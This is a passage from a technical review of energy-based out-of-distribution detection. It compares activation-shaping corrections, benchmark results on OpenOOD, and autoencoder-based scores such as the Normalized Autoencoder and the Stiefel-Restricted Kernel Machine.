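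The two invented inputs show what each step does when only the largest of the four activations counts towards Q_p:

| Correction | ID energy | OOD energy |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5.72 | −7.54 |
| Pruning alone (ASH-P) | −3.63 | −7.03 |
| Pruning and rescaling (ASH-S) | −28.9 | −21.3 |
| Rescaling alone (SCALE) | −45.8 | −22.9 |

The factor is exp(2.5/1.2), or 8.0, for the ID input and exp(3.9/3.5), or 3.0, for the OOD input. If the denominator is instead the sum of the two largest activations, the factors are 3.1 and 2.9. SCALE then gives energies of −17.8 and −21.5, again in the wrong order, so whether the correction works can depend on the choice of p.

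The table below gives average FPR95 in per cent. The ImageNet averages all cover the same four OOD sets, and the CIFAR averages cover the six sets that Liu and colleagues used in 2020.

| Score | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, DenseNet-101 | CIFAR-100, DenseNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain energy | 58.41 | 26.55 | 68.45 |
| ReAct | 31.43 | 26.45 | 62.27 |
| DICE | 34.75 | 20.83 | 49.72 |
| ASH-P | 50.32 | 23.45 | 64.53 |
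| ASH-B | 22.73 | 20.23 | 48.73 |
| ASH-S | 22.80 | 15.05 | 41.40 |
| SCALE | – | 12.57 | 38.99 |

For ImageNet, Xu and colleagues' main results use the OpenOOD test sets described below.

### Why ASH works

Djurisic and colleagues did not explain why ASH improves detection. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to rescaling and argue that pruning hurts detection. They model activations as Gaussian values with the negative ones set to zero, and assume that the ratio of mean to standard deviation is higher for ID inputs than for OOD inputs. Under these assumptions, for some range of p, the largest activations make up a smaller share of the total for ID inputs. Pruning then removes more from ID inputs and brings the two sets of energies closer together. Rescaling moves them further apart because ID inputs get the larger factor. In their ImageNet experiment, AUROC fell steadily as they pruned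 more without rescaling. When they rescaled without pruning, AUROC rose as p increased to 85.

Yet pruning alone improved on plain energy in every average that Djurisic and colleagues report, as the ASH-P row above shows. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) also found that pruning alone raised average AUROC slightly on ImageNet, from 84.03% to 85.44%. On CIFAR-10, however, it lowered AUROC from 90.00% to 89.47%.

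Guglielmo and Masana then tested Xu and colleagues' assumption about the ratio of mean to standard deviation on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and ImageNet-200 (a subset with 200 classes). It failed in three of these four set-ups. But SCALE improved average AUROC in every set-up except CIFAR-10, so it must have helped in at least two where its assumption fails. Rescaling clearly produces most of ASH's gain, since it lowers FPR95 on ImageNet from 50.32% to 22.80%. The theory does not reliably predict when rescaling will help, and the claim that pruning hurts is too general.

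### Results under one protocol

The papers above differ in their networks, test sets and methods of choosing parameters. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) provides a shared benchmark with fixed data splits. Each classifier has near and far OOD test sets and, for choosing parameters, an OOD validation set that shares no classes with the test sets. For CIFAR-10, the near OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs of objects), and the far OOD sets are SVHN, Textures, Places365 and MNIST (handwritten digits). The benchmark excludes 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes.

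For ImageNet, the near sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, which contain photographs of other classes, and the far sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. Zhang and colleagues sorted these sets by how difficult they were for detectors, because similarity is hard to define for a thousand varied classes. Scores on near OOD for ImageNet are therefore lower partly because of this grouping.

These are average AUROC values in per cent, calculated from Guglielmo and Masana's results for each test set:

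| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100, all sets | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.0 | 90.7 | 78.6 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Largest logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 80.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 80.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | 80.5 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| DICE | 78.3 | 84.2 | 79.8 | 73.1 | 90.9 |
| ASH-S | 80.3 | 84.2 | 81.5 | 79.5 | 96.5 |
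| SCALE | 82.6 | 86.5 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 96.5 |

Energy and the largest logit always perform within 0.6 points of each other, so most of the energy score's advantage over softmax confidence comes from the size of the largest logit. On CIFAR-100, energy beats softmax confidence on both near OOD (80.9% against 80.3%) and far OOD (79.8% against 77.8%).

Plain energy performs slightly worse than softmax confidence on near OOD for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The gap is much larger on OpenOOD's FPR95, which treats OOD as the positive class and so counts ID images wrongly flagged as OOD. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 averages 48.2% for energy and 37.2% for softmax confidence, and energy is worse on all six test sets. On near OOD for ImageNet, it is 68.6% for energy and 65.7% for softmax confidence.

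In 2020, the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 18 points lower for energy than for softmax confidence, but ID was the positive class. The two results also come from different networks and test sets, but both could hold for one detector. If a few OOD images have very low energies, they hardly affect the 2020 measure, but a threshold strict enough to catch them also flags many ID images. The 2020 results on Textures already suggested that some OOD images had very low energies.

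The corrections are much less reliable than their own papers suggest. SCALE raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 94.57% to 97.27% in Xu and colleagues' experiments, but lowered it from 90.0% to 85.2% on OpenOOD. Such reversals can occur even on the same test set. On Textures, DICE raised AUROC from 86.43% to 88.18% with Sun and Li's DenseNet but lowered it from 89.47% to 81.86% with OpenOOD's ResNet-18, so the network or the choice of p must be responsible.

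Guglielmo and Masana's measurements suggest that whether ReAct helps depends on the network. The largest activations were higher on OOD images than on ID images in the ImageNet ResNet-50, which is the assumption behind ReAct, but lower in the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. ReAct helped on the ResNet-50 and slightly hurt on the ResNet-18. The ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 had the same pattern as the one trained on CIFAR-10, so the pattern seems to depend more on the architecture than on the data.

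OpenOOD also has a "full-spectrum" test, which adds images of known classes with a changed appearance and counts them as ID. If dogs are a known class, for example, the detector should accept a blurred photograph of a dog. With ImageNet as ID data, average AUROC falls from 84.0% to 66.7% for energy and from 81.6% to 67.7% for softmax confidence, so energy loses its lead.

### Artefacts from resizing

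Two of the six OOD sets in the older CIFAR tests, LSUN-Resize and iSUN, consist of larger pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. The shrinking method can leave traces unrelated to what a picture shows. Suppose a row of pixels alternates between brightness 0 and 100 and is shrunk to a third of its length. Keeping every third pixel gives 0, 100, 0, 100, which has the full contrast between neighbours. Averaging each group of three gives 33, 67, 33, 67, which is much smoother.

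If the ID images were resized with smoothing and the OOD images by skipping pixels, a detector can tell them apart by the jagged patterns that skipping leaves, without using anything else in the images. It would then appear to recognise unfamiliar scenes but fail on the same scenes after smoother resizing. One check is to shrink larger pictures of known classes with the method used for the OOD set. If the detector flags these pictures as OOD, it is responding to the resizing.

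In Sun and Li's CIFAR-10 experiment, plain energy accepted 9.3% of LSUN-Resize images and 10.1% of iSUN images but 39.4% of Places365 images, although all three sets show scenes. This fits Hofmann and colleagues' suspicion that artefacts make the first two sets easy, but the sets also differ in other ways. Leaving out those two sets raises average FPR95 from 26.6% to 35.0% for plain energy and from 20.8% to 29.2% for DICE. DICE's advantage hardly changes, so the easy sets make both detectors look better here but don't explain that advantage. OpenOOD's CIFAR tests include neither LSUN-Resize nor iSUN.

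### Vision transformers and other recent networks

ASH-S and SCALE rely on activations being non-negative. Many recent networks have no ReLU before the last layer, including vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches) and ConvNeXt (a modernised convolutional network). Their positive and negative activations can nearly cancel in Q, or Q can be negative, so Q/Q_p no longer measures how widely the activation is spread.

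Guglielmo and Masana propose Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), which avoids this ratio and has no parameter to tune. They sort the activations of each ID image and average the sorted lists rank by rank. For a new image, they replace each activation with the average for its rank. All images then have the same set of activation values and differ only in which units hold them.

The table gives average AUROC in per cent on OpenOOD's ImageNet test sets.

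| Score | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain energy | 84.0 | 76.8 | 59.4 | 72.4 |
| ReAct | 87.2 | 84.3 | 80.9 | 79.1 |
| DICE | 83.8 | 43.3 | 58.1 | 75.5 |
| ASH-S | 89.7 | 56.2 | 26.9 | 22.7 |
| SCALE | 90.4 | 59.1 | 65.2 | 68.6 |
| RAS | 86.6 | 83.8 | 84.9 | 81.5 |
| AdaSCALE-A | 91.6 | 84.6 | 85.8 | 82.4 |

ASH-S ranks OOD images as more likely to be in-distribution than ID images on ConvNeXt-B and on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Plain energy also performs poorly on both. ReAct improves on plain energy on all four networks, perhaps because clipping large activations still makes sense when some activations are negative.

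RAS has a lower false alarm rate at 95% detection than the four older corrections in every scenario except ImageNet with ResNet-50. Guglielmo and Masana describe it as better in all of those scenarios, but ReAct has a slightly higher AUROC on EfficientNet-B0, and ASH-S and SCALE have a higher AUROC on ImageNet-200. AdaSCALE-A, a version of SCALE that adjusts the percentile for each image, has a higher AUROC than RAS on all four networks in the table. AdaSCALE-A measures how a small change to the image shifts the activations, which requires an extra backward pass through the network.

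Plain energy can also do worse than softmax confidence on newer architectures. *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) tested MLP-B, an ImageNet classifier built from fully connected layers, on eight OOD sets. Average FPR95 was 73.96% for energy, 69.84% for softmax confidence and 89.68% for DICE. However, energy beat softmax confidence on the Swin transformer in Shijo and colleagues' comparison.

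With vision-language models such as CLIP, the energy score also depends on how the similarities are scaled. CLIP compares an image with the text for each class by cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1, and multiplies the result by a constant of about 100. Without the constant, the energy at T = 1 is close to the high-temperature limit and mainly follows the mean similarity. An image with similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 then has a higher energy (−1.333) than one with 0.24 for every class (−1.339), although only the first matches a class well. Multiplying the similarities by 100 gives energies of −30.0 and −25.1, which reverses the order. Even at a suitable scale, the higher logits that Liang, Hou and colleagues found for the remaining classes on OOD images lower the energy of those images and make them harder to detect.

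Scores based on distances between features remain competitive. On CIFAR-10, the distance to the nearest training features reached an average AUROC of 92.2% on OpenOOD, and ViM (explained in a later section) reached 91.9%, compared with 90.0% for energy. On ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour score reached 82.6%, far behind SCALE. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that no method was best on every dataset. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines activation shaping with a distance score and reports an FPR95 4.91 points lower than SCALE's. Its activation-shaping component did poorly on Textures, but its distance component made up for this.

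### Energies from intermediate layers

Guglielmo and Masana (2025) applied the energy formula to hidden layers, using the outputs of a layer's units instead of the logits, in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*. These outputs do not represent classes, so neither the derivation from label probabilities nor the usual sign applies. In some layers, OOD images had lower energy than ID images.

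To find out how much information the hidden layers contain, they chose the best layer, and the better sign for it, by looking at the OOD test results. Average AUROC on ImageNet was:

| Network | Near, logits | Near, best hidden layer | Far, logits | Far, best hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 | 79.0 | 89.5 | 89.8 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 65.2 | 85.2 | 81.7 | 94.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 62.9 | 74.1 | 78.7 | 88.4 |

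The best hidden layer beat the logits in 16 of 24 comparisons across four ID datasets and three architectures. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, the logits did better on near-OOD data for all three architectures. The best layer was picked from many using the test data, which no operator could do in practice and which favours layers that did well by chance.

Guglielmo and Masana therefore tried to avoid choosing among layers by collecting the energies of all layers in one vector and scoring how unusual that vector was. They tested the Mahalanobis distance, the distance to the nearest ID vectors, and the reconstruction error of a small autoencoder. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the nearest-neighbour version did best of the three, with AUROCs of 85.1% on near OOD and 89.0% on far OOD. The autoencoder reached 81.8% and 86.2%. The energy of the logits alone was better than all three, at 87.6% and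 91.2%.

They also trained networks with the two-margin loss on every convolutional layer, using ImageNet pictures as auxiliary outliers. This raised AUROC on far OOD from 84.9% to 98.5% for CIFAR-10 but lowered classification accuracy from 82.3% to 78.2%. For CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 67.9% to 94.1% and accuracy fell from 54.8% to 50.1%.

Hidden layers are especially sensitive to changes in image quality. When the test images were CIFAR-10 pictures with altered brightness, AUROC was 56.5% for the logits and 83.0% for the best hidden layer. That sensitivity helps detect a faulty camera, but it would cause false alarms under the full-spectrum test, where such pictures count as ID.

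## Reconstruction error as an energy

An autoencoder's reconstruction error can serve as an energy only if it is high for unfamiliar inputs. Ordinary training lowers the error on the training data but does nothing to keep it high elsewhere, so the autoencoder may also reconstruct outliers well. Most of the models below are designed to prevent this failure, called outlier reconstruction.

### Why autoencoders copy unfamiliar inputs

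*Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021) trained an autoencoder on MNIST's handwritten digits. The autoencoder accurately rebuilt some other images, including a black square, characters from other alphabets and fragments of digits. It could not rebuild a picture of a shirt, so it had not simply learned to copy every image. Its AUROC was close to 100% for detecting pictures of clothes but only 52.3% for detecting digits with the top or bottom half erased.

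Yoon and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder rebuilds the parts of an image separately, so a low error does not mean that the parts belong together. For example, an autoencoder trained on digits can rebuild half a digit because it can rebuild the strokes. When the team left one digit out of training and used it as OOD data, the AUROC was 53.7% for the digit 9, which looks much like a 4 overlaid on a 7, and 13.1% for the digit 1.

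Simple images cause the most extreme failures. An autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 17.5% on SVHN and 0.6% on images of a single uniform grey. Uniform images are easier to reconstruct than photographs, so the ranking was almost entirely backwards.

Even a point far from the training data can have a small reconstruction error. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that a fully trained linear autoencoder reconstructs some points perfectly at any chosen distance from the data. Suppose all training points lie on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The encoder can keep the average of the two coordinates, and the decoder can use that average for both output coordinates. The nearby point (0.5, 0.7) then becomes (0.6, 0.6), with a squared error of 0.02, but (100, 100) is unchanged, with an error of zero. Bouman and Heskes also show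 that a simple ReLU autoencoder can reach the same solution.

A shorter latent vector limits what the network can copy, but the right length is hard to choose. With 9 as the left-out digit, Yoon and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 74.8% with four latent dimensions, 82.5% with eight and 52.5% with 32. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) still describes the conditions for reliable detection by reconstruction as insufficiently understood.

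### The slope and the height of an energy surface

Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Structured Energy Based Models for Anomaly Detection*, obtained an energy and a reconstruction error from the same network. For inputs that are plain vectors, their energy is

E(x) = ½|x − b|² − Σⱼ hⱼ(x),

where b is a learned vector and the hⱼ are the outputs of the network's last layer. These outputs grow at most linearly with distance, so the squared term eventually dominates and the energy rises far from the data. The linear autoencoder above has no such term.

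Maximum-likelihood training would require samples from the model. Zhai and colleagues avoid this with score matching, which fits the gradient of the log-density with respect to the input. The partition function doesn't depend on the input, so this gradient is just −∇E(x). In practice, they add Gaussian noise to each training input and train the function

f(x) = x − ∇E(x)

to recover the clean version. A network trained to remove noise in this way is a denoising autoencoder, and its reconstruction here is one step downhill on the energy surface. Rearranging the formula gives the reconstruction error:

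|x − f(x)|² = |∇E(x)|².

The energy measures the height of the surface at x, and the reconstruction error measures the square of its slope. Near a hilltop the two disagree, because the surface is high there but almost flat. Take the one-dimensional energy

E(x) = (x² − 16)²/256,

which has valleys at x = −4 and x = 4 and a hilltop between them at x = 0. Its slope is x(x² − 16)/64.

| x | Energy | Slope | Reconstruction | Reconstruction error |
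|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.19 | −0.33 | 3.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | −0.12 | 0.62 | 0.015 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.56 | 1.88 | 4.13 | 3.52 |

If x = 3 is an ordinary ID input, both thresholds must be set high enough to accept it. Both scores can still flag x = 6. The point x = 0.5 has five times the energy of x = 3 but only about a seventh of the reconstruction error, so a detector based on the error accepts it. That detector also accepts the hilltop, where the reconstruction error is zero.

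The scores can also disagree near the bottoms of valleys with different widths. In a valley of the form E = ½ku², where u is the distance from the lowest point, the squared slope is k²u², or 2k times the energy, so both scores rank inputs within that valley in the same order. But if the data occupy a wide valley and a narrow one, where k is larger, an input in the narrow valley gets a larger reconstruction error than an input with the same energy in the wide one.

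Zhai and colleagues argue that local maxima should matter little in practice, because the chance that an outlier sits near one shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. Their argument leaves out saddle points, which rise in some directions and fall in others, and where the slope is also zero.

Their experiments covered tables, sequences and images. The table gives F1 scores in per cent, using the best threshold rule of each kind from the same trained model:

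| Data | Energy | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| KDD99 (network connections) | 73.99 | 73.28 |
| Thyroid (medical records) | 83.75 | 83.86 |
| Usenet (messages) | 74.75 | 73.14 |
| CUAVE (spoken digits) | 84.02 | 82.68 |
| NATOPS (hand signals) | 90.22 | 87.92 |
| FITNESS (health trackers) | 82.28 | 80.97 |
| Caltech-101 (photographs) | 91.59 | 90.77 |
| MNIST | 96.89 | 95.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.84 | 86.81 |

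Energy did better than reconstruction error on eight of the nine datasets, by 0.7 to 2.3 points, though the smallest gaps may be noise because the paper gives no measure of spread. The training method mattered more than the choice of score. On the first three datasets, an ordinary autoencoder scored 4.4 to 5.7 points below the reconstruction error of Zhai and colleagues' model.

Zhai and colleagues also picked seven Caltech-101 outliers that looked like the normal class. All seven had reconstruction errors below the threshold and energies above it, as the hilltop example predicts. They chose these images to illustrate the point, so the seven cases don't show how often the reconstruction error catches an outlier that the energy misses. They also didn't test a combination of the two scores, which *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) treats as complementary.

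### The Normalized Autoencoder

Yoon and colleagues made the reconstruction error itself the energy. Their Normalized Autoencoder has the density

p(x) = exp(−E(x)/T)/Z, with E(x) = |x − x′|²,

where x′ is the reconstruction of x. Here the error is the height of the surface, whereas in the 2016 model it was the squared slope. Ranking inputs by reconstruction error and ranking them by the model's density therefore give the same order.

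As with other energy-based models, each update in maximum-likelihood training lowers the reconstruction error on training inputs and raises it on samples drawn from the model. If the autoencoder reconstructs an unfamiliar input well, that input has a high density under the model. A good sampler will therefore eventually produce inputs like it, and training will then raise their reconstruction error.

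If a linear autoencoder's encoder multiplies by a matrix W and its decoder by the transpose of W, the density is a Gaussian, provided that the autoencoder copies no direction perfectly. The autoencoder on the diagonal fails this condition because its error is zero along an infinite line, which makes the partition function Z infinite. For images, the limited range of pixel values keeps Z finite, so the training samples have to prevent perfect copying instead.

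Drawing these samples is the difficult part. Yoon and colleagues begin with an autoencoder trained in the ordinary way, and then repeat these steps for each sample:

1. Take a latent vector saved from an earlier iteration or, 5% of the time, a random one.
2. Move it through 10 or 20 small, noisy steps towards latent vectors whose decoded images have a low reconstruction error.
3. Decode the result into an image.
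4. Move the image itself through 40 or 50 more noisy steps towards lower reconstruction error.

They call this on-manifold initialisation, because step 3 starts the search on the set of images that the decoder can produce, where well-rebuilt images tend to lie. Each noisy step has the form

x_new = x − (λ/T)∇E(x) + σε,

where λ is the step size and ε is standard Gaussian noise. In theory σ² should equal 2λ. For MNIST, Yoon and colleagues used λ = 10 and σ = 0.05. By a formula that Das and colleagues give for the effective temperature, σ²T/(2λ), this corresponds to a temperature of 0.000125 instead of 1. The samples therefore gather in the places with the very lowest error and only roughly follow the model's density.

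Whether the method works depends on where each search starts. Contrastive divergence starts at a training image, so a few steps never reach distant images that the autoencoder reconstructs well. Persistent contrastive divergence mostly continues from earlier samples, as JEM does. Averaged over the ten left-out digits, the AUROC was 67.9% with contrastive divergence and 68.2% with the persistent version, about the same as the ordinary autoencoder's 67.7%. With on-manifold initialisation, it was 95.5%.

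The results for individual test sets, as AUROC in per cent, show the largest gains where the ordinary autoencoder ranked inputs backwards:

| Training data | OOD data | Ordinary autoencoder | Normalized Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST without 1 | the digit 1 | 13.1 | 91.9 |
| MNIST without 9 | the digit 9 | 53.7 | 93.4 |
| MNIST | half-erased digits | 52.3 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | uniform grey | 0.6 | 96.3 |
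| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 17.5 | 92.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 65.5 | 88.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 65.0 | 81.9 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 pixels | SVHN | 10.2 | 98.5 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 pixels | CelebA | 32.5 | 94.9 |

Both autoencoders have the same architecture, and for each experiment Yoon and colleagues tuned their settings on OOD images kept out of the test sets, so the comparison is fairly convincing. On SVHN and CelebA, the Normalized Autoencoder also did at least as well as Liu and colleagues' classifier energy (91% and 78%), although it used no labels. But none of these tests includes near-OOD photographs such as those in CIFAR-100.

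Detection takes a single pass through the autoencoder, but training is slow. An epoch took 10 minutes on one V100 graphics processor for MNIST and 500 seconds for CIFAR-10. Fifty epochs therefore take about eight hours for MNIST and seven for CIFAR-10, on top of the ordinary training beforehand.

Several settings can also make the method perform poorly. In shortened runs with 9 as the left-out digit, AUROC was 55.2% without ordinary training first and 94.5% after 50 epochs of it. Restricting latent vectors to length 1 raised AUROC from 66.2% to 95.7%. The Normalized Autoencoder did worse than the ordinary one with eight latent dimensions or fewer (72.3% against 82.5% at eight) and better only with 16 or more.

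### Unstable training and a hidden collapse

Particle physicists have since tested the method on jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025), the CMS Collaboration, which runs one of the large detectors at CERN, trained on simulated jets from events with top quarks and looked for jets that hypothetical dark-matter particles would produce. An ordinary autoencoder had an AUROC close to 50%. Its detection improved early in training, then got worse as its reconstructions improved. Shortening the latent vector from six numbers to as few as two did not help.

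The Normalized Autoencoder also failed because its training minimised D, the average energy of the training data minus that of the samples. Once the data energy had reached its minimum, training could reduce D only by raising the sample energy, and eventually both energies grew without limit. Yoon and colleagues had added a penalty on the squared energy of samples to prevent this. The CMS physicists instead minimised log cosh(D), which is lowest when D is zero.

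That stopped the divergence, but after about 4,000 epochs the model began reconstructing outliers again while D stayed near zero. Suppose the error is 0.1 on all the training data and throughout a surrounding region three times as large. Samples from the larger region also have an average error of 0.1, so D is zero even though the model accepts far too many inputs. The new loss may contribute to this because its gradient is tanh(D) times the gradient of D, so it stops correcting the model whenever the two average errors are equal, wherever the samples lie.

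The physicists could not tell from any combination of the two energies when to stop training. The Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the samples would have to move to match the training data, gave a useful warning because it rose when the collapse began and required no OOD examples. Training directly on this distance removed the instability, and detection was as good as or better than with the earlier versions. However, computing the distance took about 90% of the time for each batch and could make training ten times slower. Each jet had only eight features, and estimates of the distance converge more slowly as the number of dimensions grows.

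Das and colleagues used jet images of 40 × 40 pixels. Jets from top quarks typically have three prongs, while the simpler and more common jets from lighter quarks and gluons have one. An autoencoder trained on top jets reconstructed the simpler jets too well and had an AUROC of 39.1%, which normalised training raised to 80.7%. When the autoencoder was trained on the simpler jets and used to detect top jets, normalised training raised AUROC only from 89.5% to 90.4%. At a strict threshold that detected 20% of the top jets, the ordinary autoencoder did better, with one false alarm per 107 simpler jets rather than one per 75.

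They also tested whether the energy follows the density. On two-dimensional data with a known density, the learned and true log-densities had a correlation of 0.979. The true density of jets is unknown, so they trained one Normalized Autoencoder on each kind of jet and compared the difference between the two energies with a classifier's estimate of the log-density ratio, finding a correlation of 0.851. This supports an approximate link, but they had to set the temperature by hand to get the right scale, and a classifier could easily distinguish the model's generated jets from real ones.

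### Denoising error as an energy

Zeng (2023), in *How to Construct Energy for Images?*, uses the error of a denoising autoencoder. The score adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image x, lets the network r remove it, and compares the result with the clean image:

U(x) = |x − r(x + noise)|²/(2σ²).

Zeng calls this the "texture energy" and also defines a "semantic energy" on the latent vectors, by decoding a vector into an image and applying the same formula. Zeng uses both to generate images, first taking 20 sampling steps in the latent space to find a rough image, then 90 in pixel space to add detail. For detection, Zeng uses only the texture energy, with σ = 0.05. The Stiefel-Restricted Kernel Machine, described in the next section, also defines an energy on the latent space.

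With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the AUROC was 99% on SVHN, 86% on CelebA and 99% on blends of two CIFAR-10 images, but only 62% on CIFAR-100. Zeng suggests that CIFAR-100 is probably too similar to CIFAR-10. Similarity alone cannot explain the result, because a model trained with class labels in Zeng's comparison reached 91% on the same pair, and the energy score from Liu and colleagues' ordinary classifier reached 87%.

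A more likely reason is that the texture energy measures how well a network restores fine detail. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain the same kind of small photograph and differ mainly in which objects appear. A network that can clean up a picture of a truck can probably clean up one of a bus. House numbers have a different texture, which is enough to detect them. Zeng reports no detection results for the semantic energy, so it is unclear whether it would help on CIFAR-100.

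### Training an energy network and an autoencoder together

*Learning Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection* (Zemouri, 2026) uses separate networks for the energy and the autoencoder, and each helps to train the other. Each training sample takes ten noisy steps towards lower energy, passes through the autoencoder, which pulls it towards realistic images, and then takes ten more energy steps. The energy network learns to give these samples a higher energy than real images. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct the samples from noisy copies and to produce outputs with low energy.

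Zemouri trained the two networks only on MNIST, in 13 runs. The main benefit was in image generation. A version of the Fréchet distance, which measures how much generated digits differ from real ones, fell from 18,985 for an ordinary denoising autoencoder to 3,463 for the jointly trained one, and to 2,834 with the energy steps added.

For OOD detection, the three best cases had AUROCs of 96.80%, 97.40% and 98.35%, and FPR95 values of 15.75%, 9.76% and 1.21%. Zemouri monitored these measures throughout each training run and reported the best values. The paper mentions no separate OOD validation set, so the checkpoints were in effect selected using the test data.

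The paper compares four ways of choosing a checkpoint without OOD data, such as taking the last one or the one with the largest energy gap between real images and samples. But it applies them only to image generation and does not give the AUROC of the checkpoints they select. It also reports that the best checkpoints for detection were often not the best for generation.

Taking the maximum can inflate a score. If a detector's true AUROC stayed at 95% and its measured value varied independently by about one point between checkpoints, the best of 100 checkpoints would average 97.5%. Successive checkpoints are not independent, so the real effect is probably smaller, but the published figures are not enough to estimate it.

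The paper also doesn't name its OOD datasets, and the choice of dataset matters a great deal on MNIST. Yoon and colleagues' ordinary autoencoder detected clothes almost perfectly there but did little better than guessing on half-erased digits. Zemouri uses the energy alone as the detection score and doesn't compare it with the autoencoder's reconstruction error or with a score that uses both.

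## Training an autoencoder with a latent energy term

The Stiefel-Restricted Kernel Machine (St-RKM) is an autoencoder whose training objective includes the usual reconstruction error of the image and a latent energy term, which measures how far the image's latent vector lies from a learned subspace. Training requires neither class labels nor OOD examples. *Unsupervised Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection using Stiefel-Restricted Kernel Machine* (Tonin, Patrinos and colleagues, 2021) uses the model as a detector and compares the latent term alone with the sum of both errors.

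"Energy" here means the objective that training reduces. The term comes from restricted kernel machines, a framework that rewrites methods such as principal component analysis with visible and hidden variables, so that the objective resembles the energy of a restricted Boltzmann machine. Tonin and colleagues use the objective's value directly as a score, without a partition function.

### The two scores

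Pandey, Schreurs and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangled Representation Learning and Generation with Manifold Optimization*, designed the St-RKM to generate images and to separate factors such as colour and size. It has three parts:

- The encoder φ turns an image x into a latent vector φ(x) of ℓ numbers.
- The matrix U has ℓ rows and m columns, with m ≤ ℓ. The columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so UᵀU = I. They span an m-dimensional subspace of the latent space.
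- The decoder ψ rebuilds the image from the part of φ(x) that lies in this subspace.

The model is named after the Stiefel manifold, which is the set of all such matrices U. The image experiments used ℓ = 50 and m = 10.

A vector h of m numbers picks out a point Uh in the subspace. The objective for one image is

J(x) = |φ(x) − Uh|² + λ |x − ψ(UUᵀφ(x))|².

The second term does not contain h, so the best h is the one that minimises the first. Because UᵀU = I, the first term expands to

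|φ(x)|² − 2hᵀUᵀφ(x) + |h|².

Its derivative with respect to h is 2h − 2Uᵀφ(x), which is zero when h = Uᵀφ(x). The point Uh is then UUᵀφ(x), the closest point in the subspace to φ(x). Substituting it gives the two detection scores, where x′ is the decoder's output:

- latent projection error: |(I − UUᵀ)φ(x)|²
- full energy: |(I − UUᵀ)φ(x)|² + λ|x − x′|², with λ = 100.

Suppose φ(x) = (3, 4) and U = (1, 0)ᵀ. Then h = 3, and the closest point in the subspace is (3, 0). The remainder is (0, 4), so the projection error is 16. If the pixel error is 0.05, the full energy is 16 + 100 × 0.05 = 21.

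The decoder receives only (3, 0), so it would produce the same image if the latent vector were (3, 0) before projection. The projection error measures the part of the latent vector that the decoder never uses. It can also miss outliers, since a latent vector of (300, 0) has a projection error of zero however far it is from the latent vectors of the training images. Bouman and Heskes found the same weakness in linear autoencoders.

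### Alternating training

For a fixed encoder, the best subspace captures the most variance in the latent vectors. Principal component analysis (PCA) on the mean-centered latent vectors finds this subspace. Since the encoder is non-linear, Pandey and colleagues describe the whole procedure as a form of kernel PCA. But training also changes the encoder, moving the latent vectors of the training images closer to the subspace.

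The training alternates between the networks and U:

1. Encode a batch of images and subtract the mean latent vector.
2. Update the encoder and decoder with Adam, a standard gradient method.
3. Update U with Cayley Adam, a version of Adam that keeps its columns at right angles and of length 1.
4. After the last pass through the data, recompute U from the covariance of all the training images' latent vectors.

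Tonin and colleagues used batches of 256 images and 1,600 passes.

An ordinary gradient step would not keep the columns of U orthonormal. For example, adding (0, 0.5) to the column (1, 0) increases its length to 1.12. *Efficient Riemannian Optimization on the Stiefel Manifold via the Cayley Transform* (2020) instead uses the gradient to build a matrix W with Wᵀ = −W. For a step size α, the Cayley transform (I − αW/2)⁻¹(I + αW/2) is a rotation, so multiplying U by it preserves the lengths of the columns and the angles between them. In the example, a step of the same size gives about (0.88, 0.47), which still has length 1.

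The final recomputation of U mainly identifies individual directions, which matter for generating images. Rotating its columns within their subspace leaves UUᵀ unchanged, so it changes neither score.

Training is fast because it doesn't require generating samples from the model. Pandey and colleagues needed about 22 minutes for 1,000 passes through MNIST, whereas the Normalized Autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues took 10 minutes for a single pass. But without samples, nothing in the training raises the reconstruction error on unfamiliar inputs, so the model may still reconstruct outliers well.

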